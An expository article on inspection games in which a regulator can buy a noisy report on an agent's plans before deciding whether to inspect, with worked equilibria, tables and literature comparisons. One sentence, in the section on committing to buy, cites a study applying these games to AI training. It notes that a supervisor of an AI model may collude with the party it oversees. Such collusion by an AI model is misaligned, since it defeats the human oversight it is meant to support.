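# Inspection games in which the regulator can buy advance information about an agent's plans

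## The inspection game without advance information

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party, the agent, is supposed to follow a rule and another, the regulator, checks whether it does. Game theorists usually call them the inspectee and the inspector. The regulator pays for every inspection, so it would rather not inspect every time. The agent gains by breaking the rule if it is not inspected and loses if it is. Examples include customs searches, ticket checks on trains, the auditing of accounts and the international monitoring of nuclear material. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish inspection games from quality control, where there is no adversary because machines do not fail strategically, and from search problems, where the adversary breaks no rule by hiding, as when a submarine hides from a destroyer.

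In the basic game, the regulator decides whether to inspect without knowing what the agent has chosen in the case at hand. In a variant, the regulator can first buy a report on what the agent has decided to do, though the report may be wrong. The report's value depends on how well the regulator would have done without it, so the basic game serves as the baseline.

The models began in arms control. In the RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a longer series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In 1966 Michael Maschler dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other side's gain, and let the inspector announce its strategy in advance. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the test-ban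 phase to roughly 1961 to 1968. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then turned the field towards checking whether a state's books of nuclear material balance, known as material accountancy, which brought in the statistics of measurement error. From 1985 the work responded to the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and to the perceived failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. Practice has stayed close to the theory throughout. For example, Avenhaus and Krieger wrote their monograph as part of German support for the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose safeguards aim to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection".

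### The payoffs

The simplest version of the game has one round. The agent chooses whether to comply or violate, and the regulator chooses whether to inspect, without either seeing the other's choice first. Each cell below lists the regulator's payoff first and the agent's second.

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator inspects** | −c, 0 | −c, −f |
| **Regulator does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −d, b |

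Here b is what the agent gains from a violation that nobody inspects, f is what it loses from one that the regulator does inspect, c is the cost of an inspection and d is the damage from an uninspected violation. All four are positive, and d is larger than c. (If an inspection cost more than the damage it prevents, the regulator would never inspect and the agent would always violate.)

Two simplifications in the table matter later. The regulator loses only c when it inspects a violation, which assumes that the inspection comes early enough to stop the harm. A compliant agent loses nothing from an inspection, although real inspections can cause disruption and leak secrets.

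There are two running examples, both with c = 1 and d = 5. In the strong-penalty example, b = 1 and f = 4, so the agent has much more to lose than to gain. In the weak-penalty example, b = 4 and f = 1.

### Why neither side can settle on a certain choice

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium is pure if neither player randomises.

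This game has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one player would do better by switching. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, checks each cell in this way for a similar game between a government and a person who may or may not look for work. If the regulator inspects and the agent complies, the regulator would save c by not inspecting. Once it stops inspecting, the agent does better to violate and collect b. The regulator then prefers to inspect, because losing c is better than losing d, and once it inspects, the agent prefers to comply again.

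### The mixed equilibrium

The remaining possibility is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises and neither can gain by changing its own probabilities alone. Rasmusen's method for finding one is to equate payoffs. A player that mixes between two choices must get the same expected payoff from both, because otherwise it would drop the worse one.

Let p be the probability that the regulator inspects. An agent that complies gets 0. An agent that violates gets b with probability 1 − p and loses f with probability p, which comes to (1 − p)b − pf on average. The two are equal when

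p = b/(b + f).

This is the deterrence threshold, the chance of inspection at which the agent no longer gains by violating. The agent does best to violate every time if the chance is lower and to comply every time if it is higher.

Now let q be the probability that the agent violates. A regulator that inspects gets −c whatever the agent has done. A regulator that does not inspect loses d with probability q, so it gets −qd. The two are equal when

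q = c/d.

So the regulator inspects at the rate b/(b + f), the agent violates at the rate c/d, and neither has a reason to change. The regulator's average payoff is −c and the agent's is 0. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves the general game of this form with eight arbitrary payoffs, and its formulas reduce to these for the payoffs in the table above.

| In the mixed equilibrium | Strong penalty (b=1, f=4) | Weak penalty (b=4, f=1) |
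|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 20% | 80% |
| Violation rate | 20% | 20% |
| Uninspected violations, as a share of all cases | 16% | 4% |
| Average spending on inspections | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average damage | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Regulator's payoff | −1 | −1 |

The regulator's payoff of −1 is no better than what it could guarantee itself by inspecting every time, so it gains nothing from randomising. Yet it cannot settle on inspecting every time, because the agent would then comply, the regulator would notice that its inspections never found anything and stop inspecting, and the agent would violate again.

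Rasmusen is not convinced by the objection, which people sometimes raise, that nobody really decides such things by rolling dice. Some authorities do randomise on purpose (the US tax service picks some returns to audit at random), and in any case the model only requires that the choices look random from outside. The 20% can also describe a population. If the regulator faces many similar agents and cannot tell them apart, the equilibrium can consist of one agent in five violating for certain and the other four complying for certain.

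He takes a different objection more seriously. A player that mixes in equilibrium is indifferent between its two choices, so its own payoffs give it no reason to keep to the equilibrium rate. An agent that violated 25% of the time instead of the equilibrium 20% would lose nothing if the regulator didn't react. But the regulator would react by inspecting every time, which would end the equilibrium. The 20% is therefore better read as the level at which two adapting parties stop adjusting to each other than as a forecast of what one agent will do on a given day.

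### Why a higher penalty does not reduce violations

The agent's violation rate, c/d, does not depend on b or f. In the strong-penalty example, the penalty is four times as large as in the weak-penalty one and the temptation is a quarter as large, but the agent still violates 20% of the time. The regulator's inspection rate, however, falls from 80% to 20%.

This happens because each player's payoffs determine the *other* player's rate. Suppose the penalty rises but the regulator inspects as often as before. Violation is no longer worthwhile, so agents stop. The regulator then finds nothing and cuts its inspections until violation is just worthwhile again. The process ends when violations are common enough for an inspection to be worth its cost, and that point depends only on c and d. The higher penalty even raises the share of violations that go uninspected, from one in five in the weak-penalty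 example to four in five in the strong-penalty example. The regulator saves 0.6 on inspections but loses 0.6 in extra damage.

The result is well known and also appears in applied work. Kirstein models drug testing in sport as a game between an enforcer and an athlete, and likewise concludes that total deterrence is impossible and that heavier punishment does not make compliance more likely.

The result that heavier penalties do not reduce violations depends on the regulator caring about the penalty only as a deterrent. If the penalty were a fine that the regulator kept, the regulator would earn money by catching violators, and heavier fines would reduce violations. The violation rate would become c/(d + f), which is about 11% in the strong-penalty example and 17% in the weak one. The result also applies only in equilibrium, so it does not cover the months after a penalty goes up, when inspectors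 may still be working to the old schedule.

In this model, reducing violations requires changing the regulator's payoffs. If the cost of an inspection fell from 1 to 0.5, the agent would violate 10% of the time, the regulator's payoff would rise from −1 to −0.5, and the inspection rate would stay the same.

### Inspector leadership

The regulator does so badly because it cannot make a credible promise to inspect. Suppose instead that it can announce an inspection rate and be believed, even though it would be better off not inspecting once the agent complies. Game theorists call this ability "commitment", and they call the version of the game in which the regulator has it "inspector leadership".

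In the strong-penalty example, the threshold is 20%. If the regulator announces an inspection rate of 21%, the agent's expected payoff from a violation is 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05, so it complies and gets 0. There is no damage, and the regulator bears only the inspection cost, which averages 0.21. In the weak-penalty example, it announces 81% and the average inspection cost is 0.81. As the announced rate falls toward the threshold, the regulator's payoff approaches −0.2 in the first example and −0.8 in the second, compared with −1 in both without commitment. The agent gets 0 with or without commitment.

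At exactly 20%, the agent is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that it would then choose what suits the inspector, and noted that an inspector unwilling to rely on this could announce a slightly higher rate and do almost as well. Von Stengel argues that, because the regulator always has this option, the only consistent solution of the leadership game has the agent complying at the threshold itself. The announced rate is then b/(b + f), the same as in the mixed equilibrium, so the whole improvement comes from the agent's response.

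With commitment, the penalty matters again. The regulator's cost is c × b/(b + f), which falls as f rises, and commitment improves its payoff by 0.8 under the strong penalty but only 0.2 under the weak one. No cell of the table gives the regulator a payoff above 0, so advance information could add at most 1 to its payoff without commitment in either example, and at most 0.2 under the strong penalty or 0.8 under the weak one with commitment.

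The regulator can lead by announcing a randomised strategy, but an agent with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it will break the rule one time in five. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, regard it as reasonable in arms control to assume that only the inspector may make such an announcement.

An announced inspection rate is hard to make credible, because if the agent is certain to comply, the regulator has no reason to inspect and saves 1 for each inspection it skips. An agent that suspects this will start to violate, which returns both players to the mixed equilibrium. Maschler's solution, which von Stengel adopts, is a "roulette wheel", a randomising device whose odds the agent can verify and whose result binds the regulator. A statute that fixes the share of cases to inspect, or a separate body that draws the cases by lot, might serve the same purpose,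 but how well would depend on whether the regulator could quietly inspect less thoroughly to save money.

The regulator also has to know the threshold, and announcing an inspection rate that is too low hurts it much more than announcing one that is too high. In the strong-penalty example, an agent facing an announced rate of 19% gains 0.05 by violating, so it violates every time and the regulator's payoff drops to −4.24. Announcing 30% would have cost only 0.30. A regulator unsure of b and f should therefore err on the high side. It can go well above the threshold under the strong penalty, and even inspecting every time under the weak penalty costs only 0.2 more than the ideal.

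In the many-period game that von Stengel studies, the inspector has a limited number of inspections and the inspectee can count them as they happen. If the inspector leads by committing to a strategy, the inspectee complies as long as any inspections remain. After the last inspection, it violates in every period left, up to the number of violations it intended.

### False alarms and missed violations

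Everything so far assumes that an inspection always reveals the truth. Real inspections often rest on samples and measurements, so *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The inspector starts from the hypothesis that the inspectee has behaved legally, and rejecting it means raising an alarm. A false alarm, or error of the first kind, is an alarm about an agent that has complied. A missed violation, or error of the second kind, is a failure to raise the alarm about an agent that has violated. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) uses the name "imperfect inspection game" for models that include both errors.

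Missed violations weaken deterrence because the agent cares about the chance of being caught, not the chance of being inspected. Suppose inspections miss a quarter of violations, and a missed violation pays the agent as much as an uninspected one. In the strong-penalty example, the regulator then has to inspect about 27% of the time instead of 20%. In the weak-penalty example, the required rate is 107%, so no amount of inspection will deter the agent, even if the regulator can commit to an inspection rate. Deterrence can tolerate a miss rate of up to 80% with the strong penalty but only 20% with the weak one, an advantage of high penalties that the basic table does not show.

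False alarms make compliance less attractive. If one in ten inspections of a compliant agent ends in a false alarm, and the agent then pays the full penalty, the thresholds rise from 20% to about 22% and from 80% to about 82%. These changes are small, but the table omits the disputes and lost goodwill that false alarms create for the regulator. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspector leadership when false alarms are possible and find that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspectee that knows the announced procedures still behaves legally.

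The same two errors can occur before any inspection, when a regulator buys a report on the agent's plans. A false alarm is a report of "violate" about an agent that plans to comply, and a miss is a report of "comply" about an agent that plans to violate.

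## Buying a noisy signal before deciding whether to inspect

Suppose the regulator can pay for information about what the agent has decided to do. *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies such purchases in two-player games generally, and its idea also applies to the inspection game.

1. The agent settles on a plan, either to comply or to violate.
2. The regulator, which does not know the plan, decides whether to pay a price k for a signal.
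3. If it pays, it receives a signal of "violate" or "comply". The signal matches the plan with probability α, its accuracy.
4. The regulator inspects or does not inspect, and the agent carries out its plan.

Accuracy α runs from 1/2, where the signal is no better than a coin toss, to 1, where it is always right. False alarms and misses each have probability 1 − α. The agent knows that the signal is for sale, what it costs and how accurate it is, but not whether the regulator bought it. The agent cannot disguise its plan or change it after step 1. Only an inspection can prevent damage or trigger the penalty. The payoffs are the same as in the basic game, except that the regulator pays k if it buys the signal.

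The formulas and figures below are derived from the payoff table, not taken from a published paper, but they can be checked against a closely related model. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) considers a firm whose software raises an alarm when it detects a possible intruder. The firm then decides whether to pay for a manual check of the logs. The firm owns the software, so the signals are free. If every user is a potential hacker and manual checks always catch and undo an intrusion, the paper's formulas for the rate of hacking are the same as the formulas below for the violation rate at k = 0.

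### What the signal is worth

A regulator that would inspect after both signals, or after neither, could make the same choice without buying and save k. So a regulator that buys must intend to inspect after "violate" and not after "comply". *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) gives a more general version of this argument, in which players never pay for information they won't use and follow the signal they receive.

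The regulator can then do nothing, inspect outright, or buy the signal and follow it. At the old violation rate, q = c/d, doing nothing and inspecting outright both cost c on average. Buying the signal instead of inspecting outright saves the cost of an inspection whenever the signal is "comply".

- If the agent is complying, the signal is right with probability α and the regulator saves c. On average this is worth (1 − q)αc.
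- If the agent is violating, the signal is wrong with probability 1 − α. The regulator saves c but suffers d, so on average it loses q(1 − α)(d − c).

At q = c/d, the loss comes to (1 − q)(1 − α)c. Subtracting it from the gain gives the value of the signal before its price:

value = c(2α − 1)(1 − c/d).

In both running examples this value is 0.8 × (2α − 1). A signal that is 90% accurate is worth 0.64, one that is 70% accurate is worth 0.32, and one no more accurate than a coin toss is worth nothing. The signal is worth less at other violation rates, because the regulator then has a clearer preference between inspecting and not inspecting. The regulator therefore buys only if the price k is below this maximum. At a higher price, the old equilibrium remains.

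The formula does not include the agent's payoffs, b and f, so a given signal looks equally valuable under strong and weak penalties. But the formula holds the violation rate fixed, and the agent will change its behaviour once it knows the regulator may have a signal. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024), describing Solan and Yariv's work, separates the direct effect of knowing the opponent's strategy from the indirect effect of the opponent knowing about the spying. The indirect effect helps the regulator in one of the two examples and hurts it in the other.

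### A signal that reduces violations

In the strong-penalty example (b = 1, f = 4), buying a signal that is 90% accurate and costs 0.2 every time would raise the regulator's payoff from −1 to −0.56 if the agent kept violating 20% of the time.

But the agent would then comply, because a regulator that always buys inspects 90% of violations, and in this example 20% is enough to make violation unprofitable. Compliance would set off the same cycle as in the basic game, so the new equilibrium is also mixed. In this equilibrium, violations are too rare to justify inspecting without a signal, so the regulator sometimes buys one and otherwise does nothing.

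Let x be the probability that the regulator buys. A violator then faces an inspection with probability 0.9x. The agent is indifferent when this equals 0.2, so x = 2/9, or about 22%.

The violation rate has to make the regulator indifferent between buying and doing nothing. Doing nothing costs 5q. A regulator that buys pays 0.2 for the signal, 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) on average for inspections, and 0.5q in damage from violations that the signal misses, for a total of 0.3 + 1.3q. The two are equal when q = 0.3/3.7, or about 8.1%. In general,

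q = (k + c(1 − α)) / (αd − (2α − 1)c).

Violations therefore fall from 20% to 8.1%, and the regulator's payoff rises to about −0.41. The direct effect accounts for 0.44 of the 0.59 improvement, and the agent's response accounts for the other 0.15. Inspections fall from 20% of cases to 3.7% because the regulator now targets them much better.

Even so, more than half of the inspections find nothing, because at a violation rate of 8.1% only 44% of "violate" signals are correct. The regulator still inspects after every such signal, because an inspection is worth its cost whenever the chance of a violation is above c/d, or 20%. Solan and Yariv find that in two-by-two games more generally, the player who spies also acts on the information as if it were certain.

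The signal's price affects the violation rate but not how often the regulator buys. If the signal were free, the agent would violate only 2.7% of the time, but the regulator would still use it in 2/9 of cases. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) finds a similar deterrent effect in financial auditing, where the auditor puts in more effort when a stakeholder has a more informative private signal about the true state.

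### A signal that increases violations

In the weak-penalty example (b = 4, f = 1), suppose the signal is 70% accurate and costs 0.1. It is worth 0.32 at the old violation rate, so it again looks worth buying. If the agent did not react, always buying it would raise the regulator's payoff from −1 to −0.78.

But that regulator would inspect only 70% of violations, and deterrence in this example takes 80%. A violation would earn the agent 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 on average, so it would violate more often. As violations become more common, the regulator loses more by missing three in ten of them, until inspecting outright is as good as buying the signal. In the new equilibrium, it sometimes buys the signal and otherwise inspects outright.

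If it buys with probability x, a violator faces an inspection with probability 0.7x + (1 − x). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives x = 2/3. Inspecting outright costs 1, and buying costs 0.4 + 1.9q by the same reckoning as before, so the violation rate is 0.6/1.9, or about 31.6%. In general,

q = (αc − k) / ((1 − α)d + (2α − 1)c).

The regulator's payoff stays at −1, because it is still indifferent between buying the signal and inspecting outright, which always costs 1. The signal reduces spending on inspections, but payments to the seller and additional damage fully offset the saving.

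| | Strong penalty, no signal | Strong penalty, α = 0.9, k = 0.2 | Weak penalty, no signal | Weak penalty, α = 0.7, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of buying | – | 22% | – | 67% |
| Violation rate | 20% | 8.1% | 20% | 31.6% |
| Inspection rate | 20% | 3.7% | 80% | 61.8% |
| Spending on signals | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Spending on inspections | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Average damage | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
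| Regulator's payoff | −1 | −0.41 | −1 | −1 |

(Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The regulator can't avoid the problem by saying it won't buy the signal, because the agent wouldn't believe it. If the agent did believe it and violated only 20% of the time, the signal would be worth more than it costs, and the regulator would buy it. The agent knows this. A lower price makes the problem worse because the regulator is more tempted to buy. If the signal were free, the agent would violate 36.8% of the time.

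The regulator breaks even only because an inspection in this model prevents all of the damage. If an inspection prevented only 80% of it, the violation rate would be 25% without the signal and 37.5% with it, and the regulator's payoff would fall from −1.25 to about −1.38. The regulator would then be better off if nobody sold the signal. Cavusoglu and colleagues model a firm that recovers only part of the damage from an intrusion it detects, and they likewise find that some firms are better off without detection software because it increases hacking.

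Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, find that better information can also hurt a party that screens applicants, such as a university using test scores. More precise tests encourage more unqualified applicants to make the effort to look qualified. This harm appears when precision is already high, whereas in the inspection game the harm comes from signals that are not accurate enough.

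### How accurate the signal has to be

The two regimes meet where α equals the deterrence threshold, b/(b + f). A regulator that always buys and follows the signal inspects a share α of violations. If α is above the threshold, this is more than enough to deter violations, so they fall until the regulator sometimes neither buys the signal nor inspects. If α is below the threshold, violating remains profitable even when the regulator always buys, so violations rise until the regulator sometimes inspects without buying the signal.

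The violation rate jumps at the threshold, as the weak-penalty example shows when k stays at 0.1 and the accuracy varies:

| Accuracy | Probability of buying | Violation rate | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | 20% | −1 |
| 60% | 50% | 22.7% | −1 |
| 70% | 67% | 31.6% | −1 |
| 79% | 95% | 42.3% | −1 |
| 81% | 99% | 8.5% | −0.42 |
| 90% | 89% | 5.4% | −0.27 |

At 55% accuracy, the signal is not worth its price. Between 55% and 80%, a more accurate signal leads to more violations, because it takes a higher violation rate before the regulator prefers to inspect without buying it. At exactly 80%, the regulator always buys the signal, and any violation rate from 8.8% to 43.8% is an equilibrium. Just above 80%, violations fall by four-fifths. This sudden drop is a reason for caution in practice, because a regulator that is slightly wrong about the signal's accuracy, or about b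 and f, could be wrong about which side of the threshold it is on.

An informative signal is right more than half the time, so it can increase violations only if the threshold is above 50%. That requires b to be larger than f, meaning the agent gains more from getting away with a violation than it loses from an inspection. In the strong-penalty example, any signal worth its price reduces violations.

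This gives heavier penalties a use they lack in the basic game. If f rose from 1 to 2 in the weak-penalty example, the threshold would fall from 80% to about 67%. The 70% signal would then be accurate enough, and violations would drop from 31.6% to 12.9%.

When false alarms and misses are not equally likely, the accuracy that has to exceed the threshold is the hit rate, the share of violations that produce a "violate" signal. Suppose the seller of the 70% signal makes it more sensitive, so that it flags 85% of violations but also half of compliant agents. By the value formula, this version is worth less to the regulator at the old violation rate, 0.28 rather than 0.32. But the regulator does better with it in equilibrium. At the same price of 0.1, the violation rate is 15.4% instead of 31.6%, and the regulator's payoff is −0.77 instead of −1.

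In *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) similarly find that detection software benefits a firm only if its hit rate is above a critical value, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. A firm that configures the software optimally is never worse off for having it.

Similar thresholds appear in other models, but their consequences depend on the payoffs. In *Theoretical Models of Industrial Espionage* (Barrachina Monfort, 2012), a firm deciding whether to enter a market spies on the monopolist to learn whether it has expanded its capacity. When both firms know the signal's accuracy, the entrant does best with accuracy exactly at the threshold and gains nothing from a more accurate signal, while the monopolist would most prefer the entrant to have a perfect signal. In the inspection game,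 the regulator keeps gaining as accuracy rises past the threshold.

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, study a country that may build a bomb and an enemy that may attack after receiving a signal. They find that the country is at least as likely to build when the enemy's intelligence is less reliable. In the weak-penalty inspection game, by contrast, a signal that is 60% accurate leads to fewer violations than one that is 79% accurate. Among other differences between the games, the enemy in the bomb game cannot check the signal before deciding whether to attack, and attacking a country with no bomb harms both sides.

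### Why the share of violations inspected stays the same

In both examples, the regulator inspects a violation with probability b/(b + f), with or without the signal. This is 20% under the strong penalty and 80% under the weak one. The signal does change how often agents violate.

The reason is that in the basic game, the opponent's payoffs determine how often a player chooses each action, a rule that *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also derives. The signal gives the regulator a new way to produce the required chance of inspection, but it doesn't change the agent's payoffs, so the required chance stays the same.

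In their 2005 article, Cavusoglu and colleagues also find that the detection rate is the same whether the software helps or harms the firm, and they attribute the software's benefit to deterrence. They wrote in their 2002 paper that detection can rise or fall when the software does harm, but that paper's own equation for the hacker's payoff implies a constant rate, so the 2005 finding is more reliable.

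A regulator could therefore easily misjudge whether a signal helps. In both examples, the share of violators it catches would stay the same, and its inspections would find violations about twice as often as before. The number of violators it catches would be misleading, because it would fall from 4% of all cases to 1.6% in the strong-penalty example, where the signal helps, and rise from 16% to 25% in the weak-penalty example, where the signal does harm. To judge the signal, the regulator would need to estimate all violations, including those in cases it did not inspect, for example by inspecting a random sample of cases regardless of the signal.

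A compliant agent's chance of being inspected falls from 20% to about 2% in the strong-penalty example and from 80% to 53% in the weak-penalty one. The payoff table does not count this reduction, but it is a benefit where inspections disrupt honest work, and it also makes compliance somewhat more attractive.

The rate stays constant only if the regulator was willing to inspect before the signal existed. Suppose only 15% of agents are in a position to violate. Even if all of them did, the violation rate would be below the 20% at which inspecting is worthwhile, so the regulator would never inspect and would lose 0.75 on average. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) describes the same outcome when opportunities for wrongdoing are rare. With the 90% signal and the strong penalty, violations would fall to 8.1% of all cases, and the regulator would inspect 20%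 of violations instead of none. In Cavusoglu and colleagues' model, the software also increases detection in such a case.

### Committing to buy

Commitment helps the regulator here, as it does in the basic game. In the strong-penalty example, suppose the regulator can credibly announce that it will buy the 90% signal slightly more than 2/9 of the time and inspect after every "violate". If it buys the signal 23% of the time, a violator faces an inspection with probability 20.7% and has an expected payoff of about −0.04, so the agent complies. The regulator then pays only for the signals and for inspections after false alarms, which cost 0.23 × (0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.07. Committing to inspections without a signal costs 0.20.

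In the weak-penalty example, the regulator can announce that it will buy the 70% signal in just under two-thirds of cases and inspect outright in the rest. This deters the agent at a cost of about 0.60, compared with 0.80 for commitment without the signal. Commitment therefore makes the signal useful, whereas without commitment the same signal increases violations by more than half. Si and Zhou report a similar reversal, in which a principal always gains from greater precision if it can commit in advance to an approval standard.

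| Regulator's payoff | Strong penalty (α = 0.9, k = 0.2) | Weak penalty (α = 0.7, k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, no commitment | −1 | −1 |
| Signal, no commitment | −0.41 | −1 |
| No signal, commitment | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Signal and commitment | −0.07 | −0.60 |

This announcement is at least as hard to make credible as an announced inspection rate. The regulator must keep buying signals about an agent it knows will comply, and must pay for an inspection after every "violate" signal even though it knows each one is a false alarm.

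One remedy is to give the job to someone with different incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to the training of AI models, notes that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment but may collude with the party it supervises. *Auditing with Signals* (Macho-Stadler and Perez-Castrillo, 2000) assumes that a tax authority can commit to an audit policy and has a free signal of each taxpayer's true income. The signal is about income rather than a plan, but the authority has the same difficulty keeping to its policy.

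A regulator that cannot commit to a whole policy may still be able to make its purchase visible. Suppose it must subscribe before the agent settles on a plan, and the agent can see whether it has. Once it has subscribed, each signal is effectively free. In the strong-penalty example, violations would fall to 2.7% and the regulator's payoff would be about −0.34 after paying for the subscription, compared with −0.41 if it buys in secret. In the weak-penalty example, subscribing would give it a payoff of −1.1, so it would visibly decline to subscribe and violations would stay at 20%. Barrachina Monfort finds something similar when the monopolist can see which spying system the entrant has chosen. The entrant never buys more accuracy than the threshold, and in some cases it buys none, however cheap the system is.

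## General results for two players

The theory in this section covers any two-player game with finitely many choices, including the inspection game. The player who can buy information, here called the buyer, corresponds to the regulator, and the observed player to the agent. Solan and Yariv's 1998 working paper sets out the theory for games in which the players move in turn and may spy on each other. Their 2004 article uses games in table form and allows only one player to spy. The numerical examples below are calculated from the payoffs given and do not come from either version.

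### Information devices and their prices

The information for sale is about the observed player's response policy, meaning what the player will do in each situation that may arise. In the inspection game, the policy is a single choice to comply or violate. In other games, it can cover events that never happen, such as what a shop would do if a rival opened next door. Nobody could learn that by watching the shop's ordinary conduct.

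An information device is a rule that gives, for each plan the observed player might have, the probability of each signal the buyer might receive. A 90% accurate signal, for example, is a device with two plans and two signals. A useless device gives the same probabilities whatever the plan, and a perfect one gives a different signal for every plan. If there are more than two plans, a device can distinguish some of them well and others not at all.

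The buyer chooses a device from a menu with fixed prices, or buys nothing. *Strategically Acting on Information* describes a menu on which more precise devices cost more. In an equilibrium with espionage, the buyer sometimes buys a device and responds to each signal in the best way given the odds it implies, and the observed player cannot gain by changing its plan.

Sources differ on whether the observed player sees what the buyer has bought. Barrachina Monfort writes that Solan and Yariv focus on the case where the observed player sees the precision of the chosen device. In the calculations below, that player knows what is for sale but does not see the purchase, as in the inspection game with a signal.

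### Correlated and semi-correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, the two players randomise independently. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, introduced in 1974, drops this restriction. A mediator draws a pair of recommendations from a known joint distribution and tells each player only their own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best to follow their recommendation, given what it implies about the other's. A traffic light works this way, since a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to have red.

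A mediator of this kind can't help in the inspection game. An agent told to comply obeys only if its chance of being inspected is at least b/(b + f), and an agent told to violate obeys only if that chance is no higher than b/(b + f). So the regulator must inspect compliant agents at least as often as violators. But the regulator follows its own instructions only if violations are at least as common when it is told to inspect as when it is told not to. Both conditions hold only if the two players' choices are independent, which gives the ordinary mixed equilibrium.

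If an agent ignores the mediator and violates instead of complying, the regulator's instruction stays the same. In a game with espionage, the bought signal depends on what the agent actually plans, so it usually changes when the agent switches to violating. Compliant agents can therefore face very few inspections and still have no reason to violate.

The keywords of Solan and Yariv's 2004 article include "semi-correlated equilibria", the name for the joint distributions that espionage can produce. The logic of the game imposes two conditions on such a distribution:

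- Whenever the buyer takes an action, that action is its best choice given how likely each plan is in those cases.
- Every plan that the observed player sometimes uses gives it the same average payoff, and no other plan would give it more.

The second condition holds because the observed player picks its own plan and would drop any that gave it a lower payoff than another. But in an ordinary correlated equilibrium, a player doesn't choose which recommendation it receives, so it can obey one that gives it a lower payoff than another would have.

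Solan and Yariv's 1998 abstract describes the equilibria with espionage as a subset of the correlated equilibria. Under the ordinary definition, this cannot be true of the inspection game, because the game has only one correlated equilibrium and a signal can produce other equilibrium outcomes. The description requires a broader definition of correlated equilibrium, in which the recommendation to the buyer can depend on the observed player's actual plan.

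### Which payoffs are attainable

The main theorem of the 2004 article characterises the distributions over the players' payoffs that an equilibrium can produce. Barrachina Monfort calls it a sort of "folk theorem", after the results on repeated games showing that equilibrium allows a wide range of outcomes. A distribution counts as attainable if some menu of devices and prices would support it. According to Barrachina Monfort's summary, the attainable distributions with espionage are exactly the "non-degenerate" semi-correlated ones. "Non-degenerate" presumably excludes cases in which the buyer learns nothing.

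In the inspection game, the agent's payoff stays at 0, but the regulator's can be anywhere between −1 and 0 in both running examples, depending on which devices are for sale. So the theorem rules out very little about the regulator's payoff unless one also knows the devices and their prices.

Barrachina Monfort also reports that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when information can be bought. There is no reason to pay for information about a plan that is already certain. Mixed equilibria can change once information is cheap enough, as in the inspection game, and new equilibria can appear.

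### A chain-store example

The chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978, has an established shop (the incumbent) and a possible competitor (the entrant). If the entrant opens a shop, the incumbent can fight by starting a price war or accommodate by sharing the market. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the entrant's first.

| | Incumbent plans to accommodate | Incumbent plans to fight |
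|---|---|---|
| **Entrant enters** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Entrant stays out** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |

The incumbent wants the entrant to believe it will fight, because the incumbent earns 4 if the entrant stays out. But once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out, the entrant enters, the incumbent accommodates and each gets 1. If the incumbent could commit to fighting before the entrant decided, it would get 4. Game theorists call this outcome the Stackelberg equilibrium with the incumbent as leader.

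Now suppose that incumbents choose a response policy in advance and carry it out, and that an entrant can pay 0.1 for a signal of the policy that is 90% accurate. An entrant that buys the signal enters if it indicates "accommodate" and stays out if it indicates "fight". Solan and Yariv find that when espionage is cheap enough, some incumbents fight and others accommodate. These payoffs allow two such splits.

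In one case, entrants either buy the signal or enter without it. Let φ be the share of incumbents that plan to fight. Entering without the signal earns 1 − 2φ on average. Buying it earns 0.9(1 − φ) − 0.1φ − 0.1, which simplifies to 0.8 − φ. The two payoffs are equal when φ = 20%.

The share of entrants that buy, x, must make fighting and accommodating equally profitable for incumbents. A fighter earns 4 when an entrant buys and receives a correct signal, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 3.6x. An accommodator earns 1, plus 3 more when an incorrect signal keeps the entrant out, so it averages 1 + 0.3x. The two averages are equal at x = 1/3.3, about 30%.

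This split is unstable. If slightly more than 20% of incumbents fight, buying the information becomes better than entering without it. More purchases make fighting more profitable, so the share of fighters grows further. If slightly fewer than 20% fight, the reverse happens until everyone accommodates. The violation rate in the inspection game is not a tipping point like this, because more violations lead to more inspections, which discourage violations.

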